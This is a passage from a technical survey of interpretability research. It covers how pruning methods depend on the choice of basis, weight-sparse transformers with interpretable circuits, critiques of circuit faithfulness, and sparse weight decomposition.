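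| Method | Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Changes the scores | Changes the scores |
| Wanda | Changes the scores of incoming weights only | Changes the scores |
| EWC | Changes the scores, but not the penalty on an equivalent update | Changes the penalty |
| SSD | No effect | Changes which weights shrink |
| TIES | Can change the trimming, but not the signs | Changes both |
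| K-FADE | Has an effect only through the damping | No effect |

Magnitude pruning is the most sensitive to the choice of basis because it uses only the stored weight values. Consistent with this, the learned rotation cut magnitude pruning's perplexity on Qwen2.5-72B from 734 to 5.4, but SparseGPT's only from 4.9 to 4.8.

### Training a transformer to have meaningful axes

One can train a model so that its native axes matter, rather than search for better axes after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models with nearly all weights equal to zero on Python code. After each AdamW step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. They gradually tightened the limit until about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited activations so that about a quarter were nonzero.

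The limit on the number of nonzero weights gives even the residual stream's coordinates a special role. A rotation can turn the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which compute the same thing in the new basis but use four nonzero weights instead of one. Spreading a concept over many coordinates therefore uses more of the allowed weights.

To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks used two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron detected quotation marks, and the other was positive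 for double marks and negative for single ones.

Another circuit stored the nesting depth of a list in residual coordinate 1249, as an average over the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is much stronger evidence for the meaning of a coordinate than a description of its top activations.

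Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size shrank the circuits but worsened the model's predictions. Widening the model with the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Some units in the more complex circuits remained polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that it is still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

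Small circuits can also mislead. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* mostly reproduced the difference in circuit size. But it also found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit for the sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", had about 10 units. Some units had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. The author had set deleted units to zero rather than to their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. These results are stronger evidence against the method of extracting circuits than against sparse training.

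In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights rather than circuits. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75 percent of the damage on new text while applying to no more than half of all tokens. Rules passed reliably for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues. In two models with the same architecture and training text, the figure was 9.6 percent for the sparse model and 1.5 percent for the dense one. Sparse training helped, but most nonzero weights still had no rule that passed reliably.

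Sparse models may be more useful for studying other models than for replacing them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a five-layer model trained on children's stories as ground truth for testing interpretability methods. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed a sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark.

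Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate an existing weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices, without sparse training. They treat each column of A with the matching row of B as one unit. For replacements of equal accuracy, this gave circuits with fewer connections than other methods in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and it used less than 1 percent of their training data. But the method counts connections to native residual coordinates, and there is little reason to expect ordinary training to make those coordinates meaningful. Repeating the decomposition on a rotated copy of the model would show whether the small circuits depend on that basis.
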